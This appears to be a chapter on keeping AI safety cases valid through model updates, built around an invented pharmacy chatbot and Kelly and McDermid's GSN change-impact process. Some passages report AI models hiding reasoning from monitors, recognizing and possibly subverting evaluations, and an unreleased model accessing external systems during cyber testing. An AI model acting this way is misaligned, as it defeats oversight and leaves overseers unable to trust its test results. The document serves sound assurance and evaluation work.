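The May card also restated earlier models' scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, after OpenAI updated the software and began adjusting for the length of answers. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 47.9 and GPT-5.1 Instant scored 50.8. Adjusting for length brought both to 49.6, because GPT-5.3 Instant wrote shorter answers.

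METR (2026), a research organization that estimates models' "time horizons", made a larger restatement. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, corrected some existing ones and moved to a new harness. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, from 138 minutes to 214. Comparing the old GPT-4 figure with the new GPT-5 figure would therefore understate the progress between the two models.

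METR's human baseline is weakest on long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have times from people who did them, and the rest rely on estimates. In a later analysis, METR (2026) calculated that 80 percent of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The same analysis describes an error in the statistical code. Correcting it cut recent models' 50 percent time horizons by up to 20 percent, so the trace record should include the analysis code too.

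### When several pieces of evidence share a fault

Several pieces of evidence that agree can make a safety case look stronger than it is, because they may share a fault. Suppose the pharmacy uses its judge to grade both the 3,000 test answers and a weekly sample of live conversations. If the judge overlooks doses given in tablets, both reports may show no overdoses. The trace record should link both reports to the judge, so that anyone who discovers the fault can find both.

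Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two judges each miss 25 percent of overdoses, and their misses are independent, about 6 percent get past both. If they miss exactly the same overdoses, 25 percent still get past both. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tests safety judges on answers to questions in Chinese, similarly advises that the models that create reference labels should not also validate them.

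Datasets can create the same dependence. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported results from CoT-Control, a test of whether a model can shape its written reasoning on request. OpenAI wants a low score because a model that can do this might hide its intentions from monitors. Some of the test's tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which OpenAI had stopped reporting scores months earlier. Tests that reject correct repairs matter less here because CoT-Control grades the reasoning, not the repair. Memorized problems could still affect the result if they lead the model to reason less, since OpenAI notes that shorter reasoning is easier to control. An engineer would need to recheck this evidence but would have no reason to discard it immediately.

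Developers also use judges from the same family as the model under test. In the May card, GPT-4o grades GPT-5.5 Instant for gender stereotypes, and OpenAI points to earlier agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and human ones. In the July card, GPT-5.6 Sol judges the realism of simulated coding sessions in which it also did the work. It compared real sessions with simulated ones and picked the simulated one as real 42 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it could not tell them apart. The model might overlook flaws that it tends to produce, which would make the simulation look too realistic. It might also recognize its own style, which would make the simulation look less realistic than it is. Having people or another company's model judge the same pairs would help reveal either bias.

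### How to keep results comparable

The simplest precaution is to pin versions, which means fixing and recording every part of the test. For the pharmacy, the input manifest behind the test report should record the judge's exact version, the full grading instructions, the versions of the harness and analysis code, the sampling settings and the server's limits. Pinning stops working if the supplier retires a rented judge, and it also preserves any faults the test had at the start.

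When the judge has to change, the team can use the new judge to regrade the old model's stored answers. Suppose the old judge flagged violations in 3.6 percent of the old model's answers, and the new judge flags them in 3.0 percent of the new model's. If the new judge also flags 3.0 percent of the old model's stored answers, the test provides no evidence of improvement. Regrading takes little work because nobody has to run the old model again, but the team must have kept the complete answers and not just the scores.

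Regrading can also reveal that the original grader was too generous. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written repairs from Epoch AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human repairs that the projects had adopted, so METR scaled the results to allow for their strictness. After this adjustment, the models' average pass rate was still 24 percentage points lower than under the automated tests. Because METR reused Epoch AI's runs, a fault in those runs could affect both organizations' results.

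If the prompts, harness, sampling settings or questions have changed, the team needs to run both the old and new models under the same conditions, because the old model might have answered differently from its stored answers. To isolate the effect of its new harness, METR similarly ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose from 122 minutes to 164 and o3's fell from 94 to 78, but METR attributed most of the revisions to its estimates to the changed tasks and to chance.

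Side-by-side runs are possible only while the old model is still available. METR recalculated estimates for 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. If the pharmacy's safety case relies on checkpoint 14, the comparison also has to use that checkpoint, not a later version. OpenAI's system cards compare a new model with the latest versions of earlier models, which may differ from the versions first released.

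None of these steps shows whether the judge is right. For that, people have to label a sample of answers, including some that the judge did not flag. The team can then estimate how often the judge catches violations and how often it raises false alarms, and correct the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of violations caught − false alarm rate).

For the replacement judge that reported 3.96 percent, this gives (3.96 − 1) ÷ (75 − 1), or 4 percent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction and multiplies the reported rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirm as harmful. This removes false alarms but does not account for violations the judge missed.

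Labeling takes a lot of reading when violations are rare. To find 100 violations, people would have to read about 2,500 randomly chosen answers if the true rate were 4 percent, and about 100,000 if it were the pharmacy's target of one in a thousand. The pharmacy could instead plant answers with known overdoses and count how many the judge catches. It would have to write new ones after each retraining to match the new model's style.

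## Describe the change and classify its likely consequences

An engineer needs to know what an update changed before they can use the pharmacy's trace record. A release note such as "improved tone" gives them almost nothing to look up. A fuller description lets them narrow the search before anyone runs a test.

### What a change description contains

The team should write down what it altered and why, which version it started from, what data it used, and what it deliberately left alone. For the friendlier chatbot, the entries might look like this (the details are invented):

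| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changed | The weights: fine-tuning turned checkpoint 14 into checkpoint 15 |
| Why | Customers complained that the answers sounded cold |
| Starting version | Checkpoint 14, the one customers were using |
| Data and method | 8,000 conversations that copywriters rewrote in a warmer tone, with the dataset's hash; the model learned to imitate the pharmacy's side |
| Held fixed | System prompt 7, decoding and reasoning settings 3, filter 5, usage policy of March 2026 |
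| Expected effect | Warmer wording and the same doses |

The data entry could have prevented the filter's failure. Anyone who read twenty of the rewritten conversations would probably have seen "three tablets" and could have asked whether the filter recognized it. The "held fixed" entry separates the parts the team froze on purpose from those nobody thought about, and a program can confirm the entry by comparing hashes. The expected effect is a prediction that later tests can contradict.

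A list of datasets can leave out an important change in how the developer trained the model. Anthropic (2025) disclosed such a change in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Training had probably discouraged that model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. Anthropic moved away from this kind of training in the later models Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 so that it could rely more on their reasoning as evidence. A safety case that depends on a monitor reading the model's reasoning needs to record such a change.

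For an entirely new model, the baseline may differ from claim to claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 presents the model as an upgrade to Opus 5 and compares its general harmlessness with that model's. It compares chemical and biological abilities with those of Claude Mythos 5.1, and the robustness of cyber safeguards with that of Claude Fable 5.1. This is reasonable because the closest precedent for one claim may be a poor one for another, but the description then has to name a baseline for each claim. The card also covers what stayed the same, including the expanded biological safeguards that Anthropic had already applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

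Some changes start outside the development team. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other physical AI systems, lists human behavior, task scope, hardware, software and tools among the things that can alter a system's capability and risk. If a school starts recommending the pharmacy's chatbot to teenagers, someone should write a change description even though no file has changed.

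### Classify by what the engineers did

Classifying an update by the type of engineering work is the easiest method, and a team can do it before the update exists. The likely consequences depend on the type of claim as well as the type of change. Four types cover most of a safety case for an AI system:

- **Lack of a dangerous capability:** the model cannot guide a novice through making a poison.
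- **Tendency to behave safely:** the model advises an overdose in fewer than one in 1,000 dosing questions.
- **Strength of safeguards:** the filter blocks overdose advice.
- **Operating procedures:** a pharmacist reads a sample of conversations every week.

The table below gives a default verdict for each combination. The defaults are working assumptions based on how each change works, so a test result overrides them. "Post-training" means all training after pretraining, and "new post-training" means redoing it from the same pretrained model. Any claim that names the old version needs new wording, whatever its verdict.

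| Change | Lack of a dangerous capability | Tendency to behave safely | Strength of safeguards | Operating procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | Reuse: the weights are the same | Recheck: the model processes the whole prompt before every answer | Recheck: new phrasing may get past a filter | Reuse: staff do the same work |
| Higher reasoning effort | Recheck: longer reasoning may solve harder problems | Recheck: the model may reach different answers | Recheck: monitors have more reasoning to read | Reuse: staff do the same work |
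| Quantization | Reuse: rounding the weights is unlikely to add an ability | Recheck: rounding can tip a close choice between two tokens | Recheck: the model may refuse less reliably | Reuse: staff do the same work |
| Filter replacement | Reuse: the model is the same | Reuse, if testers graded answers before filtering | Revise: the claim and its evidence describe the old filter | Recheck: staff may receive more alerts, or different ones |
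| Narrow fine-tuning | Recheck: training may add an ability or bring out a hidden one | Recheck: effects may spread beyond the training topic | Recheck: the filter may miss a new style of answer | Reuse: staff do the same work |
| New post-training | Recheck: the model may use tools or reason better | Revise: the developer may have changed the intended behavior | Recheck: the model learns to refuse during post-training | Recheck: staffing and alert levels suited the old model |
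| New pretrained model | Revise: the argument relied on the old model's limits | Revise: the argument relied on the old model's habits | Recheck: a more capable model may help users evade filters | Recheck: new abilities may call for new checks by staff |

Capability claims still hold after a prompt edit only if the original tests were demanding enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to such tests, including testing models without the safety training that might hide an ability and considering what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. If testers have already tried many prompts, the developer's new prompt is unlikely to reveal much more. If they tried only the product's prompt, the verdict should be "recheck". The verdict for quantization also has an exception, because rounding the weights might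 bring back some of an ability that the developer trained away.

Claims about tendencies don't have this protection, because they describe what the model does in its actual setup. The table therefore lists "recheck" even for a short prompt edit.

Even operating procedures, which seem the safest to reuse, depend on how much work reaches the staff. If a new filter sends the pharmacists 400 alerts a week where the old one sent 40, they may start dismissing alerts without reading them, like the train drivers who cancelled their warning buzzer.

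The main weakness of this method is that one label can cover very different changes. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt is a prompt edit, and so is telling the chatbot never to refuse a question. Ranking edits by length would not solve the problem, because the text of an edit alone is not enough to predict its effect. In Zhang's experiment with judge models, the same rewordings of the judge's instructions greatly changed DeepSeek V3's results but barely changed GPT-4.1's.

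### Classify by the size of the change

Developers of the most capable models have also used size to decide when to repeat their tests. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is the clearest example. Anthropic first asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

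- The model's performance on automated tests in risk-relevant domains had risen by the equivalent of at least four times the "effective compute".
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become 1.5 times as efficient, effective compute rises about 4.5 times, which is over the fourfold limit. With twice the computing power and the same gain in efficiency, it rises about threefold, which is under the limit. In practice, Anthropic planned to estimate the increase from the model's performance, so the measure partly reflects the effect of a change, though it is expressed as a size. A model would count as a fourfold increase if it did as well on relevant tasks as the baseline model would have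 done with four times the training compute.

Anthropic planned to track this measure during pretraining, but it had no metric for later improvements such as fine-tuning, better prompts and better scaffolds, so it used calendar time to account for them. The interval was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) records that it once finished its evaluations three days late and used the extra time to improve them. In October 2024 it doubled the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

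A model that met neither condition needed no further testing under the policy, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, decided otherwise. That made some sense for a policy about catastrophic capabilities, but it would be a poor rule for a whole safety case. The pharmacy's fine-tuning would have met neither condition, because it used very little computing power and took far less than six months, yet it invalidated the argument for the filter.

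### Classify by the measured effect

Anthropic has since dropped both conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and was still the latest version in early December, relies on the company's judgment of a model's capabilities and risks. It covers three kinds of risk: chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research and development. Anthropic commits to publishing:

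- a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose relevant risks it has already publicly analyzed
- a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose sabotage or automated-research risks significantly above those it has publicly analyzed
- a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers all its publicly deployed models and the riskiest internal ones

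Anthropic's Risk Reports no longer have to coincide with releases, and they may cover similar models as a group if Anthropic justifies the grouping. They must discuss noteworthy changes to safeguards since the previous report, so they can cover a change to a filter even when the model stays the same.

The policy gives no number for "significantly". Anthropic had used a similar phrase in an earlier commitment to write a sabotage report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out a dangerous level of research ability now required more subjective assessments than it liked. A developer using judgment can consider evidence that a formula omits, but it also gets to decide whether its own update needs more work.

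That discretion matters because a developer may have reason to prefer one answer. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report the company's argument that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, since costly measures or a pause would follow. They welcome the Risk Reports but note that these still rely largely on self-reporting. The pharmacy has the same problem on a smaller scale. The team that wants to release a friendlier chatbot would also have to pay for the tests, so someone outside that team should assign the class.

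Risk Reports can also miss recent releases, because each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication and the next may appear six months later. A model released just after the coverage date could go about seven months before a Risk Report covers it, although its system card would describe tests from the time of release. For internal models, the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, so a slow determination delays the analysis.

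In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi gives July 15 as the coverage date of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) and remarks that a one-month gap now seems long. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 more than two months after July 15, and the model's system card reaffirms the report's low rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. However, the report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Anyone who applies the rating to a newer model therefore needs a reason to think that no such sudden change has happened.

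The condition for internal models became more important on November 30, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A model that stays inside the company cannot meet a condition about public deployment, however capable it is.

OpenAI plans to tie safety reports more closely to releases by publishing them with each new model launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The underlying policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), focuses on capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach.

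Reports published at launch come too late for some problems. In August, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes how the company then tightened its controls, paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and began preparing a new version of the framework.

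Google DeepMind tests its models against alert thresholds at regular intervals. These tests provide some warning before a model becomes dangerous, but only for capabilities that have a threshold.

### Capability can stay level while behavior changes

A capability comparison can miss a lot about an update, as Opus 5.5 shows. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in chemical and biological abilities, and was the same or slightly better at AI research. A team with only those results might class the update as minor.

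The behavioral results were more mixed. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but it did worse on surveillance and influence operations. In tests of the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards in customers' versions, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and it refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran the behavioral tests alongside the capability tests. A team that waited for a large capability gain before testing behavior would have missed these changes.

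A change in behavior can also weaken the tests themselves. Anthropic designed its 2025 sabotage report to extend to later models with similar capabilities and risks. It judged that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. While the report was under review, both of those 4.5 models had shown signs of recognizing evaluations, which Anthropic treated as a warning that future models might subvert its alignment tests. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, its score may stay the same or improve while becoming weaker evidence of good behavior.

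### Small updates can add up

Suppose a developer makes four updates, each worth a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute. Each update is well below a fourfold limit if the developer compares the new model with the one before, but together they amount to about a fivefold increase (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the fourth update would have exceeded the limit, because each model was compared with the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment.

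Under version 3.4, the baseline can move more often, because a model counts as already analyzed if Anthropic has discussed the relevant risks in a system card. Each release can therefore become the standard for the next, and a series of modest improvements might never include a "significantly more capable" model. Each model would still have had some analysis, but the main protection against gradual change is the regular Risk Report, which is required however small the improvements are.

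Behavior can drift in the same way. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot starts with an overdose rate of 0.4 per 1,000 dosing questions, and each update raises the rate by a fifth. After six updates the rate is about 1.2 per 1,000, above the pharmacy's limit of one. The first increase would be hard to detect even with 30,000 test questions, because there would be about 12 overdoses before the update and 14 after it. Comparing the first version with the seventh would give about 12 and 36, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

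The pharmacy should therefore keep one fully assessed version as a fixed reference and compare every update with both that version and the one customers are using. It should also keep a list of all updates since the last full assessment and set a date for the next one, in case many small changes don't meet any other trigger for reassessment.

The list also helps with combinations of changes. One team might edit the system prompt to make answers shorter while another installs a filter that needs a full sentence to recognize an overdose. Each change could pass tests with the old version of the other part, but the two could fail together. Before release, someone has to test the combination that customers will get.

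### Decide where to look first

The three methods give results at different times, because the type of engineering work is known at the planning stage, the amount of training once training ends, and the effect only after testing. When the results differ, the team should start with the strictest one and relax it only with evidence about the claim in question. The team should also spot-check a few elements marked "reuse" at each update, because otherwise it will never learn how often the defaults are wrong.

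For the friendlier chatbot, the table marks the capability, tendency and safeguard claims for rechecking, which could take weeks. Engineers can use the change description to put these checks in a better order. Its entry on data leads to the phrase "three tablets", and the trace record links the wording of doses to the filter. In less than an hour, an engineer could ask checkpoint 15 fifty dosing questions and count how many answers give the dose in tablets, before anyone pays for another run of the 3,000-question test.

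## Trace a challenge through the argument and repair it

Once engineers know what an update changed, they can work through the safety case itself. They have to find every element that the change puts in doubt and repair those that no longer hold. Kelly and McDermid set out a process for this in a 1999 conference paper and a longer journal article in 2001, after discussing the difficulties with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. It has five steps:

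1. Recognize a challenge to the safety case.
2. Express it as a challenge to particular elements of the GSN diagram.
3. Follow the diagram's links to identify the impact.
4. Decide on a recovery action.
5. Recover the damaged argument.

Steps 1 to 3 are the damage phase, and steps 4 and 5 are the recovery phase. A repair is also a change, so it can damage a part of the argument that was sound before. Engineers may have to repeat both phases several times before the safety case is consistent again.

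### Recognize the challenge

A challenge is a change or discovery that calls an element of the argument into question. It starts outside the argument, in the requirements, evidence or context that the argument takes as given. For example, after a thrust reverser deployed in flight and caused the Lauda Air accident, regulators added a requirement about inadvertent deployment. In another case, the operators of Britain's Magnox nuclear reactors wanted to run them for longer than originally intended. Nobody could have learned of either event from a diagram of the argument, so someone has to watch for such changes. A British defense standard quoted by Kelly and McDermid required contractors to keep a system for reporting, investigating and correcting any incident that might affect safety.

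Engineers can automate part of this monitoring. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes a scheme for automated vehicles in which engineers attach measurable indicators to claims and set a threshold for each. When a vehicle breaches a threshold, they look for the root cause. Early in commercial service, the right response may be to recalibrate the assumption behind the threshold without changing the structure of the argument. That is reasonable if the original figure was a rough guess. But a team that raises the threshold after every breach will end up with an indicator that never goes off, so it should have a reason for the new figure besides the breach.

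### Mark it on the diagram

Next, the engineer finds the elements that the challenge directly affects. The table pairs Kelly and McDermid's examples with invented ones for the pharmacy's chatbot. A fault tree is a diagram of how smaller failures can combine to cause a hazard.

| Challenge to | Conventional example | AI example | Element to mark in the AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A requirement | A regulator revises its safety principles for nuclear plants | A regulator cuts the acceptable rate of overdose advice from one in 1,000 answers to one in 10,000 | The claim about the model's error rate |
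| Evidence | Operating experience contradicts the failure rates in a fault tree | Pharmacists find that the judge model overlooked doses given in tablets | The reference to the report on the 3,000 questions |
| Context | An aircraft flies outside its operating limits | A school recommends the chatbot to teenagers | "Adult customers, writing in English" |

A change in requirements can affect an element other than a goal. In the nuclear example, the diagram shows the safety principles as context for a strategy of arguing over each principle in turn, so the engineer marks the context element.

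Kelly and McDermid mark a challenged element with a cross. In the current notation, explained in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), a dashed arrow shows that a claim or piece of evidence challenges part of the argument, and a cross shows that the challenge has succeeded. Engineers can also challenge a challenge. With this notation, the pharmacy could record a suspicion about its judge model as soon as somebody raises it, and add the cross only if the suspicion proves correct.

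### Follow the links

If the challenged element is a goal, strategy or solution, Kelly and McDermid's rules put three relationships in doubt:

- **Upward:** its role in supporting the goals or strategies above it. A top goal has nothing above it.
- **Downward:** its role as the parent of the elements beneath it. A solution has nothing beneath it.
- **Sideways:** its relationship to its own context.

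The upward rule matters most when evidence fails. A faulty test report casts doubt on the error-rate claim, and through it on the top claim. If the report supports several claims, the doubt spreads up every branch that cites it.

The downward rule matters when the wording of a claim changes. Suppose the regulator's new limit changes the claim from "fewer than one in 1,000" to "fewer than one in 10,000". The test report is still accurate, but it is too weak to support the new claim. A model that gave overdose advice in exactly one answer in 10,000 would pass a test of 3,000 questions about 74 percent of the time. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, as in the original argument, the testers would need about 30,000 questions with no overdose advice in the answers.

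A challenge to a context element or an assumption spreads further. It reaches every goal, strategy or solution that cites the element, and everything beneath them, because lower elements inherit context without repeating it. The pharmacy's claim about its error rate does not mention adults, but the testers wrote their questions with adults in mind. When teenagers start using the system, the engineer has to consider the top claim, the strategy, the two claims beneath it and both test reports. Each of these then counts as challenged, and the three rules above apply to it.

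Which claims a challenge reaches depends heavily on where the writer attached the context. The assumption that the chatbot writes doses in milligrams is attached to the claim about the filter, so a challenge to it reaches that claim and the report on the 500 planted overdoses, and then the top claim. The challenge does not directly reach the claim about the model's error rate.

Kelly and McDermid's rules list relationships to examine, and the engineer decides at each one whether doubt spreads across it. Without that judgment, doubt would spread from a faulty report to the whole diagram, because the report affects the top claim and everything else sits below that claim, including branches unrelated to the report. Kelly and McDermid expect the engineer to follow a path only until finding a suitable repair.

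### Settle what the context means

The rules for context are hard to apply because sources differ on how far a challenge to a justification spreads. Kelly and McDermid treat justifications like assumptions, so a challenge to one spreads to everything beneath it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) limits a justification to the element it is attached to. An engineer who follows the standard will check fewer elements, so a team should agree on one rule before it starts.

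There is a deeper ambiguity in context elements themselves. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, considers three things that somebody might mean by attaching a system definition to a claim:

- The system in use matches the definition.
- This is the system that the argument is about.
- A reader can find details in this document.

The first is a claim that somebody has to check, because a false premise undermines the conclusions drawn from it. The second only clarifies the argument, so it cannot be true or false. The third has no definite effect on the argument, because a reader could look up anything in the document.

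The pharmacy's "adult customers, writing in English" has the same problem. If it states who uses the chatbot, it becomes false when teenagers start using it, and the claims that rely on it are in doubt. If it marks the scope of the argument, every claim may still be true of adults. An engineer who reads it that way could mark nothing as damaged and leave the teenagers outside the safety case. Writing it as an assumption ("all customers are adults") removes the ambiguity, because under the GSN standard an assumption must be true for the claim to be valid.

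### Decide what is really damaged

Following the links gives only the potential impact, so the engineer has to use knowledge of the system to work out the actual impact. Cârlan and colleagues reviewed 26 approaches to maintaining safety cases and found none that dealt with a change to a contextual assumption, so an engineer has to check by hand every argument that depends on a changed assumption.

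An engineer who wrongly clears an element misses an impact, and perhaps nobody will look at that element again. Kelly and McDermid therefore recommend annotating the diagram with a justification wherever someone decides that a change has no impact. The note also helps the next engineer understand why the argument stayed as it was.

The pharmacy's friendlier fine-tuning shows how such a note can help. An engineer in a hurry might have written "No impact on the filter claim, because nobody has changed the filter." That is true but a poor reason, since the claim also depends on how the model phrases doses. A reviewer could quickly spot the gap, but would have had nothing to question if the engineer had simply left the claim unmarked.

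A useful note records the change, the element, who made the decision, and a reason based on what the element depends on. "Checkpoint 15 still writes doses in milligrams in all 200 sampled answers" would have been a much better reason, and anyone trying to write it would have found the problem.

### Choose a repair

Kelly and McDermid suggest three questions for deciding how to recover the argument:

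- Can the team alter the requirement, for example by weakening it?
- Can it alter the context, perhaps by restricting it?
- Can it find or create additional evidence?

Engineers can also repair the argument by changing the system. For example, if they can no longer support the claim that no single failure can cause a hazard, they might add a backup component.

The filter misses overdoses written as "three tablets", so the pharmacy could weaken its claim to "the filter blocks overdose advice given in milligrams", which is true. But the GSN standard points out that after weakening a claim, the author has to revisit every higher claim that depends on it. The top claim might then need weakening too, and whoever set the requirement would have to accept the change.

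Restricting the context would stop the chatbot from answering dosing questions. This protects customers only if the product enforces it, so the team needs evidence that the chatbot declines those questions. Gathering more evidence about the existing filter would not help, because a fair test would confirm that it misses tablets. The published methods give little guidance here. Cârlan and colleagues found that 7 of the 26 approaches recommend repeating verification after certain changes but do not advise engineers on what to do if the new results are negative.

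The remaining option is to change the system, which can put other claims in doubt. The pharmacy could add a line to the system prompt telling the model to use milligrams. This takes five minutes and might restore the assumption, but like any prompt edit, it also puts the error-rate claim in doubt. Engineers could instead extend the filter to recognize tablets. The filter would then need the strength of each product, so its claim would also depend on the product database. Changing the filter is more work, but it puts fewer claims in doubt because it doesn't change the model's behavior.

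Kelly and McDermid assess a recovery action the same way as the original challenge. The engineer goes back to step 2, asks which elements the repair touches and follows the links from there. It helps to trace several possible repairs on paper before building any, since the easiest one to build may take the most work to reassess.

Tracing which claims a challenge undermines can help in choosing where to intervene. In one of Kelly and McDermid's illustrations, operating experience contradicts an analysis of how components fail. The claim about component reliability loses its support, and so in turn do the fault tree estimate, the claim about system reliability and the claim that the system is acceptably safe. A single repair could restore all four. Using more reliable components would let the original analysis support the component claim again, and the other claims could follow.

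Damage spreads up through the argument, but the engineer repairs it from the top down. The engineer starts at the highest damaged claim, decides whether it needs restating, and works down until the available evidence supports the claims. This order avoids wasted work, because changing a high claim can alter what the claims beneath it need to establish.

### A flaw in a timing tool

Kelly and McDermid apply the process to a computer-based system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The system must respond in less than 5 seconds. Four claims support this one:

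- Static analysis, which calculates timing from the program's code without running it, gives a worst-case response time of 2.7 seconds.
- The longest response that engineers measured in tests was 2.4 seconds.
- The design is simple enough for engineers to determine the worst case by testing or by code analysis.
- A built-in mechanism detects excessive or endless loops.

After the safety argument is first accepted, somebody discovers a flaw in the static analysis tool. The flaw affects the reason for believing the figure of 2.7 seconds, but the reactor's software and the true response time have not changed.

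The engineer marks the solution that refers to the timing results, which Kelly and McDermid label Sn3. Doubt about Sn3 also casts doubt on the claim that static analysis found the slowest path through the code, and therefore on the 2.7-second claim. It may also affect the 5-second claim above. But the test result does not depend on the faulty tool and is 2.6 seconds below the limit, so the 5-second claim still has support, though less than before.

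There are several ways to respond:

- Accept the damage and rely on what remains. This leaves a weaker argument, because testers can time only the cases they try and might miss the slowest one.
- Put off the repair and deal with it later, together with other changes.
- Cut away the static analysis branch and build a different argument in its place.
- Correct the tool, repeat the analysis and restore the branch in its old form.

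Kelly and McDermid consider the last option probably the most effective, since only the tool was at fault. The engineer first checks the repair for side effects and finds that repeating the analysis does not damage any other element, but must preserve assumption A10, that the instruction timings used in the analysis are correct. Using timings for a different processor would introduce a new error.

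Kelly and McDermid then suppose that the corrected tool gives 2.9 seconds. Working from the top, the engineer keeps the 5-second claim, changes the 2.7-second claim to 2.9, keeps the claim beneath it that static analysis found the slowest path, and updates Sn3 to refer to the new results. The margin below the limit has shrunk from 2.3 seconds to 2.1, which is worth recording because the next change will start from there.

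The engineer can also check the two methods against each other. If the corrected tool had given 2.3 seconds, the engineer would have known something was still wrong, because the true worst case cannot be shorter than a response testers have measured.

The team can handle the pharmacy's faulty judge model in much the same way. The chatbot has not changed, so the team can correct the judge, regrade the stored answers and restore the branch with the new figures. If the new count includes overdoses, the error-rate claim may fail, in which case the team will have to look for a repair higher in the argument.

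### How margins stop damage

A safety margin exists wherever the supporting evidence is stronger than the claim above it requires. In Kelly and McDermid's example, a hazard must occur with a probability of less than one in a million a year, and a fault tree shows that it is below one in 10 million. If new data made the estimate five times worse, engineers would have to restate the fault tree claim, but the claim above would stand. If the estimate became 20 times worse, the fault tree would no longer support the claim above. Kelly and McDermid compare the margin to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs an impact before it reaches the passengers.

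Engineers can plan for later changes. Jaradat, Punnekkat and Bate propose using sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly a result depends on each input, to derive "contracts" that help manage those changes. The approach suits hardware, where failure rates are numbers that engineers can vary one at a time.

A margin protects the argument only if someone can say how large the change might be. In Kelly and McDermid's example of failing components, the limit on system failure is one in 1,000 a year, and the fault tree estimate is 1.3 in 10,000, almost eight times lower. They still let the challenge spread to the top-level claim, which is right if nobody knows how wrong the component data are. The same applied to the reactor before the engineers repeated the analysis. Because the size of the flaw in the tool was unknown, the gap between 2.7 seconds and the 5-second limit gave little assurance,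 though the measured time of 2.4 seconds was still useful evidence of a margin.

An AI developer is often in the same position as those engineers before the new analysis. Suppose extensive tests put the pharmacy's error rate below one in 5,000, a fifth of the limit. That margin would cover a new system prompt that at most doubled the rate, but the pharmacy has to measure the prompt's effect, at least roughly, before relying on the margin.

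### When diverse evidence is only apparently diverse

An argument can also survive a challenge if it has more than one sufficient reason for the same claim. In Kelly and McDermid's example, formal analysis (a mathematical check of the design) shows that a hazard is impossible, and extensive testing on a rig has never produced it. The parts of such an argument should come from independent sources to make it robust. Kelly and McDermid suggest combining different forms of analysis and testing, separate safety mechanisms, or predictions with operating data.

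The ordinary notation does not show whether each part would be enough alone. Under the GSN standard, if two strategies support a goal, the goal needs both. An engineer who read the links this way would conclude that without the static analysis, the reactor's 5-second claim was no longer supported. Anyone who writes a diverse argument should therefore note on the diagram that either branch is sufficient, and explain why.

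They should also check that the branches are independent. The reactor's timing analysis and timing tests are both more convincing because the design is simple, so they are not fully separate. If the design had complicated paths that nobody had noticed, both the analysis and the tests might miss them.

The pharmacy's argument has a more serious weakness. It relies on a model that rarely errs and a filter that catches the remaining errors. If the model gives overdose advice in one answer in 1,000 and the filter catches 99 percent of it, about one answer in 100,000 gets through. The friendlier model might err no more often but write half of its doses in tablets, which the filter cannot recognize. Overdose advice would then reach the customer in about one answer in 2,000, which is 50 times as often as before the update.

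A team can look for such problems by using the trace record to list what each branch depends on, then comparing the lists. For an AI system, most lists will include the model's weights, and often the judge model too. A branch that depends on neither is very useful. For example, if ordinary software displayed doses from a fixed table of medicine labels, the argument that those doses are accurate would still hold after any retraining, as long as the model could not replace the displayed dose with its own.

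### Where the diagram falls short

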